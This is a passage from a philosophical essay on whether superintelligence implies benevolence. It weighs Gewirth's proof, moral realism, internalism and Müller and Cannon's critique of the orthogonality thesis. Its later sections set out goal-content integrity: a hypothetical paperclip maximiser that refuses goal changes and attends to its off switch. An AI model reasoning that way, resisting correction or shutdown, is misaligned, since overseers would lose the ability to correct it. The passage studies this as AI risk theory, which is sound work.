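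But no machine can square a circle, whatever it believes about the theorem, whereas a machine that rejects Gewirth's argument can still kill people and at worst contradicts itself. Kornai admits that contradicting oneself is a "relatively mild" pain, which people live with all the time, as when they eat cheesecake they know they shouldn't. He also discusses Robert Nozick's point that philosophers can offer only rational reasons for being rational, so someone who doesn't mind being called irrational can reject them.

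A machine might also accept the principle but not apply it to humans, much as few people extend rights to termites. Gewirth's principle protects only purposive agents, and Kornai worries that a machine might not recognise us as agents. He suggests building the ability to recognise agents deep into the machine, or proving that any rational agent ought to acquire it, but he has no such proof.

Kornai and colleagues leave open whether a machine's reasoning would control its drives. They imagine a machine that combines a theorem prover with learned numerical functions that act as instincts and desires. Designers who put one of these in charge of the other take a side in an old dispute over whether reason governs the passions or is, as Hume held, their slave. Kornai and colleagues propose testing different designs in a sandbox, where the machine can only prove theorems. This is a sensible way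 to look for a machine that obeys its ethical reasoning, but if designers have to make the reasoning control the drives, then intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Why no argument persuades every possible mind

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that no argument about anything persuades every possible mind. He would therefore expect some possible mind to reject Gewirth's proof even if someone repaired it completely.

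Yudkowsky argues that an AI's program is the AI itself, not a set of suggestions given to it. He thinks people are misled by picturing programming as giving orders to a servant, who might decide the orders are unreasonable and hand them back. On this picture, there is a ghost in the machine, behind the program, and a good enough argument is bound to reach it. Programmers could write an AI that reviews its own code and objects to parts of it, but the reviewing would also be done by code they wrote.

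Yudkowsky next argues that any mind that accepts an argument does so through some physical event, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little grey man inside. When the first machine would assent, the man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the second machine rejects the same argument. For the argument to persuade every mind, something would have to appear from nowhere and stop the little man. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

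He also reuses his counting argument for the orthogonality thesis, this time with minds of up to a trillion bits. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, he pictures all possible minds as a vast space in which humanity is a tiny dot, since all humans share the same brain architecture. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. With so many possible minds, any given argument looks very likely to leave at least one unmoved.

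The counting argument is much weaker than the physical one. A large number of cases proves little if something rules out an exception. There are infinitely many primes greater than 2, for example, and all of them are odd. Gewirth thinks logic rules out an exception here too. The physical argument is better because it describes how to build one, by taking a machine that accepts the proof, finding whatever registers its acceptance, and reversing it. The argument doesn't establish how well the altered machine would work.

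### Minds that reject arithmetic

If no argument persuades every possible mind, that is as true in mathematics as in ethics. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a later post by another author, makes this point to readers who had taken Yudkowsky's claim as a refutation of moral realism. Some possible minds don't accept that "if A, then B" together with "A" gives "B". In a Lewis Carroll dialogue, a tortoise keeps asking for another premise to justify that step, and adding premises never helps. Other possible minds expect the future to be unlike the past. If their way of reasoning has always failed, they can cite that record as a reason to expect it to work next time.

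Two minds that follow the rules of probability perfectly can still disagree. Yudkowsky imagines drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One mind concludes that the chance of red on the next draw is 5/7. Another, which began with different assumptions about the barrel, updates its beliefs by the same rule and arrives at 2/7. No evidence or argument can persuade a mind that starts with no assumptions, which Yudkowsky compares to a rock, because it would have no way to respond to them.

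The age of the earth is a matter of fact, even though some possible creationist would resist all the evidence for it. Similarly, a moral realist can grant that some possible minds would never accept the moral truth. Yudkowsky's argument counts only against the further claim that everyone who hears the moral truth must come to accept it.

Even that claim survives if it excludes the strange minds. A commenter on the later post distinguished an argument that could persuade anything, even a rock, from one that could persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. We can predict what a superintelligence would believe without an argument of the first kind. For example, every superintelligence would presumably accept modern physics, at least as a good approximation, because a mind that couldn't learn physics wouldn't be a superintelligence.

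This restriction risks making "sane" mean "persuaded by my argument". Yudkowsky mentions people who protect their generalisations about minds by defining anything that doesn't fit as not a mind. Another commenter avoided this by defining a sane mind as one with a sufficient tendency to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. That definition doesn't mention any particular argument, but a realist can still ask whether a mind that is wrong about morality meets it. A more neutral standard is whether rejecting the argument makes a mind worse at getting what it wants.

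### What it would cost to reject Gewirth

A mind that rejects arithmetic fails at practical tasks almost immediately. If it thinks that two loads of five tonnes weigh nine tonnes, the bridges it designs will fall down, and it can't confine the error to bridges because it needs addition for nearly everything. The little grey man could make a machine reject arithmetic, but that machine would be a poor engineer, so he doesn't undermine the prediction that a superintelligence would accept arithmetic.

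A machine can seemingly reject Gewirth's argument without getting worse at prediction. Consider a machine that agrees that it needs freedom and well-being, and carefully protects them by predicting who might interfere and planning accordingly, but never concludes that others *ought* not to interfere. Its forecasts about them can be as accurate as before. It can even use Gewirth's proof to predict what people who accept it will do. Accepting the conclusion, however, would stop the machine from pursuing any plan that violated someone's rights. People might punish it for such plans, but that would give it a practical reason for restraint that doesn't depend on Gewirth's proof.

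Kornai recognized this problem and proposed to look for a theorem that would answer it. He hoped to show that any system of deduction "ahead" of one that proves Gewirth's principle must prove the principle too, where one system is ahead of another if it can prove more from the same starting points. He called this a "son of Lindström" theorem, after a result that singles out ordinary first-order logic as the strongest logic with certain useful properties. If he was right, a machine could escape the principle only by accepting a system that wasn't ahead of those that prove it. Kornai expected machines that respected the principle to eventually outcompete those that didn't, and the more capable machines to restrain the wicked ones.

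He did not prove the theorem, and the formal version of Gewirth's argument makes it look unlikely. A machine could drop the premise that necessary goods ought to exist. It would then lose some conclusions about obligation, including some about what others owe it, but it would keep every theorem of mathematics and every prediction of physics, since none of them depends on that premise. It could still design weapons as quickly as before.

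Kornai also argues that a machine has more to gain from staying open to other minds' reasoning than from making itself immune to it. This is plausible for reasoning in general, but a machine could accept some of it and reject the rest. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* suggests that a mind could get along well while being hopelessly irrational on one question. A contradiction on that question wouldn't necessarily spread to the machine's other beliefs. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, but Kornai himself notes that engineers know how to design systems that don't crash on inconsistent data.

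The limited evidence from humans also counts against the claim. Kornai quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who said that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong", and E. J. Bond, who complained that it reduced moral evil to logical error. Philosophers who reject Gewirth's proof have no evident trouble running their lives. Kornai doubts that Attila the Hun, a highly intelligent agent by any ordinary standard, could have followed the proof.

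### Declining to be an agent

Gewirth's argument applies only to agents, by which he means anything that controls its behaviour by its own unforced choices and pursues purposes it regards as good. Kornai adds that a machine with a compulsion too strong to override is an instrument rather than an agent, and that its creator is responsible for what it does. Armstrong remarks that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to hold back because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. If the bomb could not override its drive to explode, Kornai would have to class it as an instrument, and its explosion would not refute Gewirth's argument.

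Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, pressed a more general form of this difficulty against constitutivism, the view that the norms of practical reason or morality come from what it takes to be an agent. One of the constitutivists he answered was Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist who derives moral requirements from the standpoint of an agent deciding what to do. The rules of chess determine how you may move a bishop if you are playing chess, but they give you no reason to play. Enoch thinks the rules of agency have the same limitation. He imagines a "shmagent", which lacks whatever feature of agency the norms are supposed to come from but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. If you told a shmagent that it was failing as an agent, it could agree and carry on as before.

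Constructivists reply that nobody can quit agency the way one can quit a game of chess. Even asking "why should I be an agent?" is looking for a reason, which is something agents do. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends the view differently, arguing that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. Parenthood may work the same way, since a father has reasons to feed his child whether or not he had any reason to become a father. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also holds that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, but it argues that both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

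These replies may well succeed for human beings, who are already agents and can't stop being agents, but they don't show that a superintelligence would have to be an agent in the sense Gewirth's argument needs. If an "agent" is anything that pursues goals effectively, every superintelligence is an agent, but it can need its freedom without thinking that anyone owes it freedom. Gewirth's conclusion is much easier to reach if an agent must also treat its own needs as claims on other people, but a machine could plan brilliantly without doing so.

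## The claim that moral truth would move any mind that knew it

One argument assumes that there are moral truths to discover and that whoever discovers them will want to act on them. A superintelligence would then become good as it learned about the world. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered this argument as one of four challenges to the theory of AI goals that includes the orthogonality thesis, and judged all four "far from conclusive". He is sceptical of the argument from moral truth but thinks it would defeat the orthogonality thesis if its premises were true.

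### Häggström's argument

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a superintelligence whose only goal is to win games of Go. Someone might tell it that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments or leave the world with less pleasure relative to suffering. The machine could agree with both statements and kill them anyway, because it cares only about Go.

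Häggström names three assumptions that together would stop it, and calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The first is moral realism. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth. He calls this "moral cognitivism", though philosophers usually use that term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false. The third is moral internalism, which he takes to mean that any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth must act on it.

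His version of internalism is stronger than the usual one, which promises only some motivation to do what one judges right. With the extra strength written out as a separate premise, the argument runs:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks about them.
2. These truths can be known.
3. Every superintelligence would know them.
4. Whoever judges an act right is motivated to do it.
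5. This motivation outweighs any rival goal.

Suppose that all of this holds for every possible superintelligence, and that the moral truths include a duty to care about others for their own sake. Every superintelligence then knows it ought to care about others, is moved to do so, and has no goal strong enough to stop it. So every superintelligence is benevolent, which is the necessity claim.

Anyone who accepts the premises must therefore reject the orthogonality thesis, so the thesis can't be used as an argument against them. Häggström noticed that he had come close to using it this way. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips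 until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the argument from moral truth denies.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the disagreement can be pictured as one about where an agent's final goal settles. As the agent learns and reflects, its goal may move through the space of possible goals before settling. It can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but always settles on what morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. Häggström adds that there could instead be a limited number of places to settle, some good for people and some bad. Both the orthogonality thesis and the necessity claim would then be false.

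Even if the argument worked, people might not survive. If hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter morally, were true, a superintelligence would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom has proposed a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals and turn almost everything else into hedonium. But if the Tall Order were true, designers could not impose this compromise, because the machine would do what morality required, whatever they had wanted.

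### A recent defence

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended a similar argument in 2023. He puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis near 50%. He starts from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. If this man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and he would start caring about Tuesdays. In the same way, Bentham's Bulldog argues, a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

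He expects the objection that such a mind might be good only at choosing means. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because choosing means is just one part of reasoning well. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that no bachelor is married. If it can discover truths like these, which nobody can observe with the senses, he sees no reason it would miss moral truths. He grants that people can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but says they can also imagine a brilliant creationist, and nobody expects a superintelligence to deny evolution.

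He also doubts that a superintelligence would have a fixed desire strong enough to resist what it had learned. Developers train AI systems and accept whatever goals emerge, instead of writing the goals in directly. Reflection has let humans overcome some of the instincts evolution gave them, and he expects a machine could do the same.

Parfit's example gives this argument less support than it seems to. The man Parfit describes makes no factual mistake. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is an arbitrary part of the calendar. Someone who replied to Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that the man's problem is therefore not a lack of knowledge or cleverness. If he is irrational, a person can know everything relevant and still be irrational, and making him more intelligent may not help.

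The 50% figure also requires a lot of confidence in the later premises. If the orthogonality thesis can fail only where moral realism is true, someone who gives realism 85% and the thesis 50% must give the rest of the argument about a 59% chance of holding, given realism. If the four remaining premises were equally likely, each given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 88%, which few contested claims in philosophy deserve.

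Bentham's Bulldog adds that the chance that realism is false may not matter much in practice, since if it is false, nothing matters and human extinction would be no loss. Many anti-realists would disagree. Häggström, for example, doubts moral realism but says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. Bentham's Bulldog's argument would at most give people a reason to act as if realism were true, which would not make a machine any more likely to be kind.

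A later forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, because more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and moral beliefs constrain final goals. The post acknowledges that this leaves Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis standing, since an agent that pursues paperclips could still be possible. It therefore supports the tendency claim rather than the necessity claim. Bentham's Bulldog is also mainly interested in what a superintelligence would probably do.

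### Whether a superintelligence would know the moral truth

Armstrong set moral realism aside in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* because philosophers disagree even about what it means and no experiment can currently settle the matter. But someone who believes in moral truths still has to say what kind of truths they are, and the answer affects the rest of the argument.

Some realists think that moral facts are ordinary facts about the world. For example, "wrong" might mean "causes needless suffering". A superintelligence could easily learn which acts cause needless suffering, but Häggström's Go player could learn this too and not care. Other realists think that moral facts are unlike any others, and that to see that an act is wrong is to see that one must not do it. This view makes it easier to believe that moral knowledge would motivate a machine, but harder to explain how the machine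 would acquire it. Each view makes one of the premises about knowledge and motivation easier to defend and the other harder, so a defender needs a kind of moral fact that makes both plausible.

The claim also requires moral truths to apply to every mind. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggested that morality is real but differs between species, because it consists of whatever allows the members of a social species to live together. On this view, human morality would be different if people were more like lions or naked mole rats. A superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and conclude that it applied only to humans.

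The best-known challenge to moral knowledge comes from evolution. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain it with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, but then find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

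Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped our values and that natural selection does not track moral truth. For example, parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and this would have happened whether or not parents really have a duty to care for their children. Joyce argues that our capacity for moral judgement evolved because it helped people cooperate, so we can explain moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched those truths.

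These arguments are about human beliefs, and a superintelligence may not have evolved. But if it learned its morality from people, it would inherit their mistakes, and if it didn't, it would need another way to find moral truths.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that general reasoning is enough. Humans evolved the ability to reason because it helped them survive, and they have since used it to discover much that was of no use to their ancestors. A commenter objected that reasoning mainly makes beliefs more coherent. He argued that many different sets of beliefs are coherent and defensible, and that reasoning moves a thinker from its starting point towards one of them without showing whether that set is true. If he is right, two superintelligences that started with different values could each reason perfectly and never agree. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning also allows people to grasp deep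 new truths, and that someone who saw nothing odd about ignoring what happens to them on Tuesdays could come to see it by reflection.

His comparison with mathematics has the same problem as Gewirth's proof. A machine that makes mistakes in arithmetic will make bad predictions, but it could be wrong about morality and still predict well. So even if a superintelligence can learn moral truths, not knowing them may never cause it problems.

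Dale and Saad stress that evolutionary debunking is extremely controversial. Some critics say that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs. It may also be more reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn most of our moral beliefs than to give up those beliefs. More limited debunking arguments could even help the defender. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but leaves universal benevolence intact, and a superintelligence that agreed with them would become less selfish. Debunking arguments therefore don't prove that moral truths are unknowable, but they do mean that a defender has to explain how anyone knows them.

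Street herself responds by giving up realism for a form of constructivism, on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from the attitudes of actual moral agents. A superintelligence could discover these facts by studying those agents. But because the facts depend on what people think, the first premise of Häggström's argument would be false, and agents with different attitudes could generate different moral facts.

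Dale and Saad also consider a machine that starts with good values and loses them because it finds a debunking argument convincing. Developers could try to keep such arguments out of its training data, but a powerful system would probably find them on the internet or think of them itself. If it noticed that someone had hidden them, it might infer that they were good arguments, since nobody would bother to hide bad ones. Greater reasoning ability could then lead a machine away from benevolence, even if its reasoning was mistaken.

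It is also hard to rule out Bostrom's suggestion that a superb planner might lack the faculty for moral understanding. A comment in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of his later book, points out that he can accept that superintelligent machines would acquire true beliefs, as long as he denies that intelligence guarantees true beliefs about the subjects people care about.

### Whether moral beliefs can motivate by themselves

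Suppose a superintelligence does know the moral truth. Whether this would move it depends on an old puzzle about three claims, each of which looks plausible:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Moral judgements necessarily motivate.
- Beliefs motivate only in combination with a separate desire.

The last claim is the Humean theory of motivation, and it is inconsistent with the other two. If I believe there is water in the glass, I will reach for it only if I want a drink. If moral judgements are beliefs of the same sort, they too should motivate only people who have some relevant desire, such as a desire to do the right thing.

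Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, describes some ways to avoid this problem. Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Other philosophers reject the Humean theory, arguing either that certain beliefs can motivate on their own or that moral judgements are a third kind of mental state with features of both beliefs and desires. Expressivists deny that moral judgements are ordinary beliefs. They think that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude towards it, which would explain why the judgement motivates.

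Häggström's argument works only if moral judgements are beliefs, because a superintelligence is supposed to arrive at them by learning facts. They must also motivate every superintelligence, including one that started with no desire to be good. So anyone who defends the argument has to reject the Humean theory.

This claim is respectable but difficult to test. A man learns that children made his shirt, concludes that it was wrong to buy it, and wants to stop buying that brand. A Humean will say that he already wanted to avoid harming children and has merely learned how. An opponent will say that his moral conclusion created a new desire. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, points out that showing that normal action always follows a desire wouldn't settle the matter, because many opponents of Hume accept this. The dispute is mainly about whether the desire has to exist before the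 moral belief.

We could not generalize even a clear result in humans to every possible machine. If moral beliefs create desires in people, they do so through some process in the brain, and an engineer could presumably build a machine without that process. This is Yudkowsky's point that no argument persuades every possible mind, applied to desires instead of beliefs. An internalist might reply that the link between moral judgement and motivation holds by definition, so no engineer could break it. But then it is doubtful that intelligence is enough for making moral judgements.

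### Strong and conditional internalism

Dung distinguishes two kinds of internalism. According to strong internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason or a motivation to do it. The argument depends on the version about motivation, since an agent can have a reason to do something without feeling inclined to do it.

Conditional internalism says that the link between moral judgement and motivation holds only for people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Philosophers add such conditions because of apparent counterexamples. Externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday cases of people who judge that they ought to do something but aren't moved to do it (Bromwich 2013). A woman with severe depression may be convinced that she ought to visit her sick father and feel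 no pull to get out of bed. A strong internalist has to say that she doesn't really judge that she ought to go, while a conditional internalist can say that she does but that her illness breaks the usual link.

A superintelligence might not meet the condition. It wouldn't be a psychologically normal human. It would be extremely good at practical reasoning, but whether that makes it "practically rational" depends on the definition. If being practically rational means choosing effective means to one's ends, then a paperclip maximiser is practically rational, and there is no obvious reason why a moral judgement must move it. If it also means being moved by what one judges right, then conditional internalism is true by definition, but nothing shows that every superintelligence would be practically rational in that sense.

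Even strong internalism doesn't specify how powerful the motive is. Another desire, such as one of Bostrom's overriding desires, may outweigh it, just as the desire to smoke can outweigh the smoker's wish to stop.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* offers two ways of connecting moral beliefs with goals. In the weaker version, believing that something is wrong gives a sufficiently rational agent some motivation not to do it, though other motives can outweigh this. The post concedes that this wouldn't guarantee that a perfectly rational, intelligent agent was moral. In the stronger version, an ideally rational agent that judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to adopt it as a final goal. This is closer to what the necessity claim needs, but a decisive reason is not the same as an overwhelming motive. The post does not show that every superintelligence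 would be ideally rational in a sense that guarantees the motive as well as the reason.

### How many philosophers accept the premises

Before replying to the argument, Dung notes that its premises are fairly popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, which Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates.

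We can't tell from these figures how many metaethicists hold both views, as the argument requires. The overlap is at most 41.2%, which would mean that every internalist is also a realist. It is at least 6.5%, because the two shares add up to 106.5%. These limits are approximate. Bourget and Chalmers, who ran the survey, left out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue, so the two percentages may come from slightly different groups (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023).

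If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). But Dung observes that realists are more likely to be externalists, as one would expect from the puzzle about beliefs and desires. A philosopher who thinks moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts can avoid the puzzle by giving up internalism, without rejecting Hume. An expressivist can keep internalism but has to give up realism as it is usually understood.

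The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, found this pattern among 931 philosophers. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* gives a correlation of 0.194 between moral realism and externalism, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This allows a rough estimate of the overlap. If p is the share of realists, q the share of internalists and r the strength of the correlation, the expected share holding both is

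pq − r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With the 2020 figures for metaethicists and the 2009 correlation, this comes to about 22%, slightly below the middle of the possible range.

The true figure is probably lower. The correlation comes from philosophers of all kinds, many of whom may never have considered how the two views fit together, whereas metaethicists specialize in such questions. The survey also didn't separate strong from conditional internalism, and Dung notes that many researchers accept only a weaker form. The share who accept both realism and an internalism strong enough for Häggström's argument must therefore be smaller than the share who accept realism and any form of internalism. We can only guess how much smaller, but the argument has much less support than one might infer from the figures of 65% and 41%.

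Support for internalism also fell in comparable departments, from 35% in 2009 to 30% in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 30% to 33%, according to *Moral motivation*, the survey's PhilPeople page on this question. Among all the philosophers who answered in 2020, 41% leaned towards internalism, 39% leaned towards externalism, and about 12% were undecided. These results don't show which view is right, and Bourget and Chalmers don't offer them as a guide to the truth because they say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

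### The superintelligent amoralist

Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. The reply relies on the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice, but is never motivated to do what she says people ought to do.

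Strong internalists can accept that there could be such a professor, but they deny that she is making a genuine moral judgement when she says "I ought to keep my promise". Some think she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean something like "what other people call right". Others think she doesn't fully possess the concept. On either account, she fails to make moral judgements because she isn't moved in the right way, and she might still be as intelligent as anyone.

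The same is true of a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement when it spoke. Dung remarks that "this is not comforting".

A moral realist can reply that if killing really is wrong, and the machine can't genuinely judge that it is wrong, then there is a truth the machine doesn't know. A superintelligence is supposed to outdo humans in practically every field, but this machine would fail to grasp something an ordinary child knows. The realist can conclude that it would not be a superintelligence.

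This answer succeeds if "superintelligence" means a mind that knows everything humans know, including the moral truth, but defining the word that way doesn't make anyone safer. A machine that lacked only knowledge of the moral truth would plan just as well. It could know how much its victims would suffer, what they believed about right and wrong, and how they would try to stop it. It could also predict which acts people would call wrong, even in situations that no philosopher had considered.

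If a government's injustice consisted of arbitrary arrests, rigged elections and hunger, a machine could predict a revolt from those facts and from how people felt about them, without being moved by the injustice itself. This is a reply to the realist who might insist that moral facts help to predict events, as when people say that a government fell because it was unjust.

If moral knowledge includes being motivated by it, skill at prediction and planning doesn't guarantee that a machine will have it. If it doesn't include motivation, a superintelligence could have all of it and remain indifferent. To avoid both results, the realist would have to define understanding without reference to motivation, then show that any mind that understands the moral facts comes to care about them. That would be a substantial discovery about every possible mind, and analysing the word "judgement" couldn't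 establish it.

Bentham's Bulldog's remarks about pleasure suggest how such a discovery might happen. Someone who has never felt pain might know all about nerves and still not understand why people avoid it. Once he feels pain, he understands why and wants it to stop, seemingly at the same moment. A machine that could feel pleasure and pain might learn in the same way that pleasure is worth pursuing.

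At best, this would teach the machine to care about its own feelings. A psychopath knows what pain is like and wants to avoid it, but may be indifferent to other people's pain. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that smart psychopaths exist. He thinks Parfit showed that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary, so a fully rational mind would care about others' feelings too, though he admits that this is controversial. The machine would also have to be able to feel pleasure, and he acknowledges that it might not be conscious.

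He suggests that an unconscious machine might try to become conscious, much as humans might want to try an unknown experience if enough aliens told them it was good. But a machine that wanted only paperclips would have a reason to decline if it expected the experience to make it care about pleasure instead, because it could predict that fewer paperclips would follow.

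## The claim that a superintelligence would rethink bad goals

This version of the claim relies on a broader notion of intelligence, which includes judging whether a goal is worth having. By that standard, a machine that refuses to learn about pleasure in case it loses interest in paperclips seems unintelligent. People question their goals. A man who has spent thirty years getting rich may decide that the money wasn't worth it and do something else with his life. A mind that outdid humans at nearly everything should be better at this too, and should eventually see that making more paperclips isn't worthwhile.

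### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this richer notion against the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI puts humanity's existence at risk.

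They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings give "intelligence" different meanings. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. In the second, the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. General intelligence may well include the instrumental kind, but then the thesis covers only some of the machine's mental abilities, and the machine could still use the others to revise its goal.

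Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout leads to a dilemma. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second needs substantial new support. Humans weigh their goals against each other, change some of them on ethical grounds and act differently as a result, and a machine with more of the same abilities should be able to do this too.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the second holds but the first is doubtful. The Go program AlphaGo plays at a superhuman level and threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world outside the board. To become dangerous, a Go machine would have to take into account that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame and consider it a mark of general intelligence. If a machine can widen the frame this far, they see no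 reason for it to stop before considering whether winning at Go matters.

They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, and she doesn't reconsider that goal. A general serving a cruel regime could be just as flexible.

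Even if the dilemma succeeds, it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be good, because reflection could change a machine's goals without improving them. Müller and Cannon don't claim otherwise. They think the view that human extinction would be ethically best has some merit, though they don't advocate it. They also think a superintelligence might come to hold that view, and they accept that a purely instrumental machine could do very serious damage.

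### Häggström's four cases

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a generally intelligent machine might go on acting on a bad goal, and think human experience counts against all of them. Häggström answers them one at a time:

- *The machine can't reflect on its goals.* He rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can do.
- *It can reflect on them but doesn't.* It would think about its instrumental goals constantly, since choosing those well is much of what intelligence is for. Whether it would think about its final goals is an open question. Humans seem to do so more than other animals, but extending that trend to machines is guesswork, and the answer may depend on the design.
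- *It reflects on its final goals but never revises them.* He thinks this is what would nearly always happen.
- *It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.* He rules this out too, because in AI theory a machine's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

The dispute therefore comes down to whether a machine that examined its final goal would change it.

### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

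If someone urges a paperclip maximiser to care about human welfare instead, it can consider the suggestion seriously and still reject it. It can rewrite its own code, so switching goals is one more action to evaluate. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make a trillion trillion paperclips by keeping its goal, but only a few billion by caring about people, who need only so many paperclips, it will keep its goal.

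An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. He thinks that for software it matters even more than survival. A program can copy itself or move to another computer, and losing one copy does little harm to its goal if another copy keeps pursuing it.

The machine can reason like this without being closed-minded. It may correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards and still refuse it. A loving father could likewise predict that a drug would make him stop caring about his children and feel fine about it. He would refuse the drug because he cares about them now, so goal-content integrity protects good goals as well as bad ones.

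Dung gives Müller and Cannon the same answer in general terms, that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to change it. A superintelligence could be fully able to reconsider its goals and still find that a new goal would get it less of what it currently wants.

However, people do change their final goals. Dung offers two explanations. The first is that the human counterparts of a machine's final goal are basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which nobody revises. But people die for their countries and their children, so they must have final goals beyond these drives, and they sometimes give up those other goals. The second explanation, which is better, is that training may fix an AI system's final goals by a process separate from its reasoning, while in humans goal formation and reasoning may be connected. If so, the stability of a machine's goals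 depends on how developers build it, and a machine whose reasoning could reshape its motives might change its goals much as people do.

Häggström also denies that the case for AI risk needs two kinds of intelligence. The paperclip maximiser thinks about goals only in order to get more paperclips, and he finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal in this way. If he is right, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. It also explains which questions beyond its immediate task a machine would consider. A machine that plays Go to win has to think about its off switch because being switched off would stop it from winning games, but it has no such reason to think about whether a win is dishonourable.

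Müller and Cannon illustrate their complaint with a list of thoughts that a superhuman Go machine supposedly couldn't have, such as that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that the machine could consider every thought on the list. Whether it would accept them depends on whether they are true, since a smarter mind is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has none, as long as the number of wins stays the same. If it means something that doesn't depend on the machine's goals, the complaint becomes the argument from moral realism.

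### When a machine would change its goal

Bostrom allows four exceptions to goal-content integrity. An agent might make keeping its word a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It may have reason to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about its goals. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. And it may delete part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. Only an agent that already wants to be compassionate would become kinder just by thinking about what to value.

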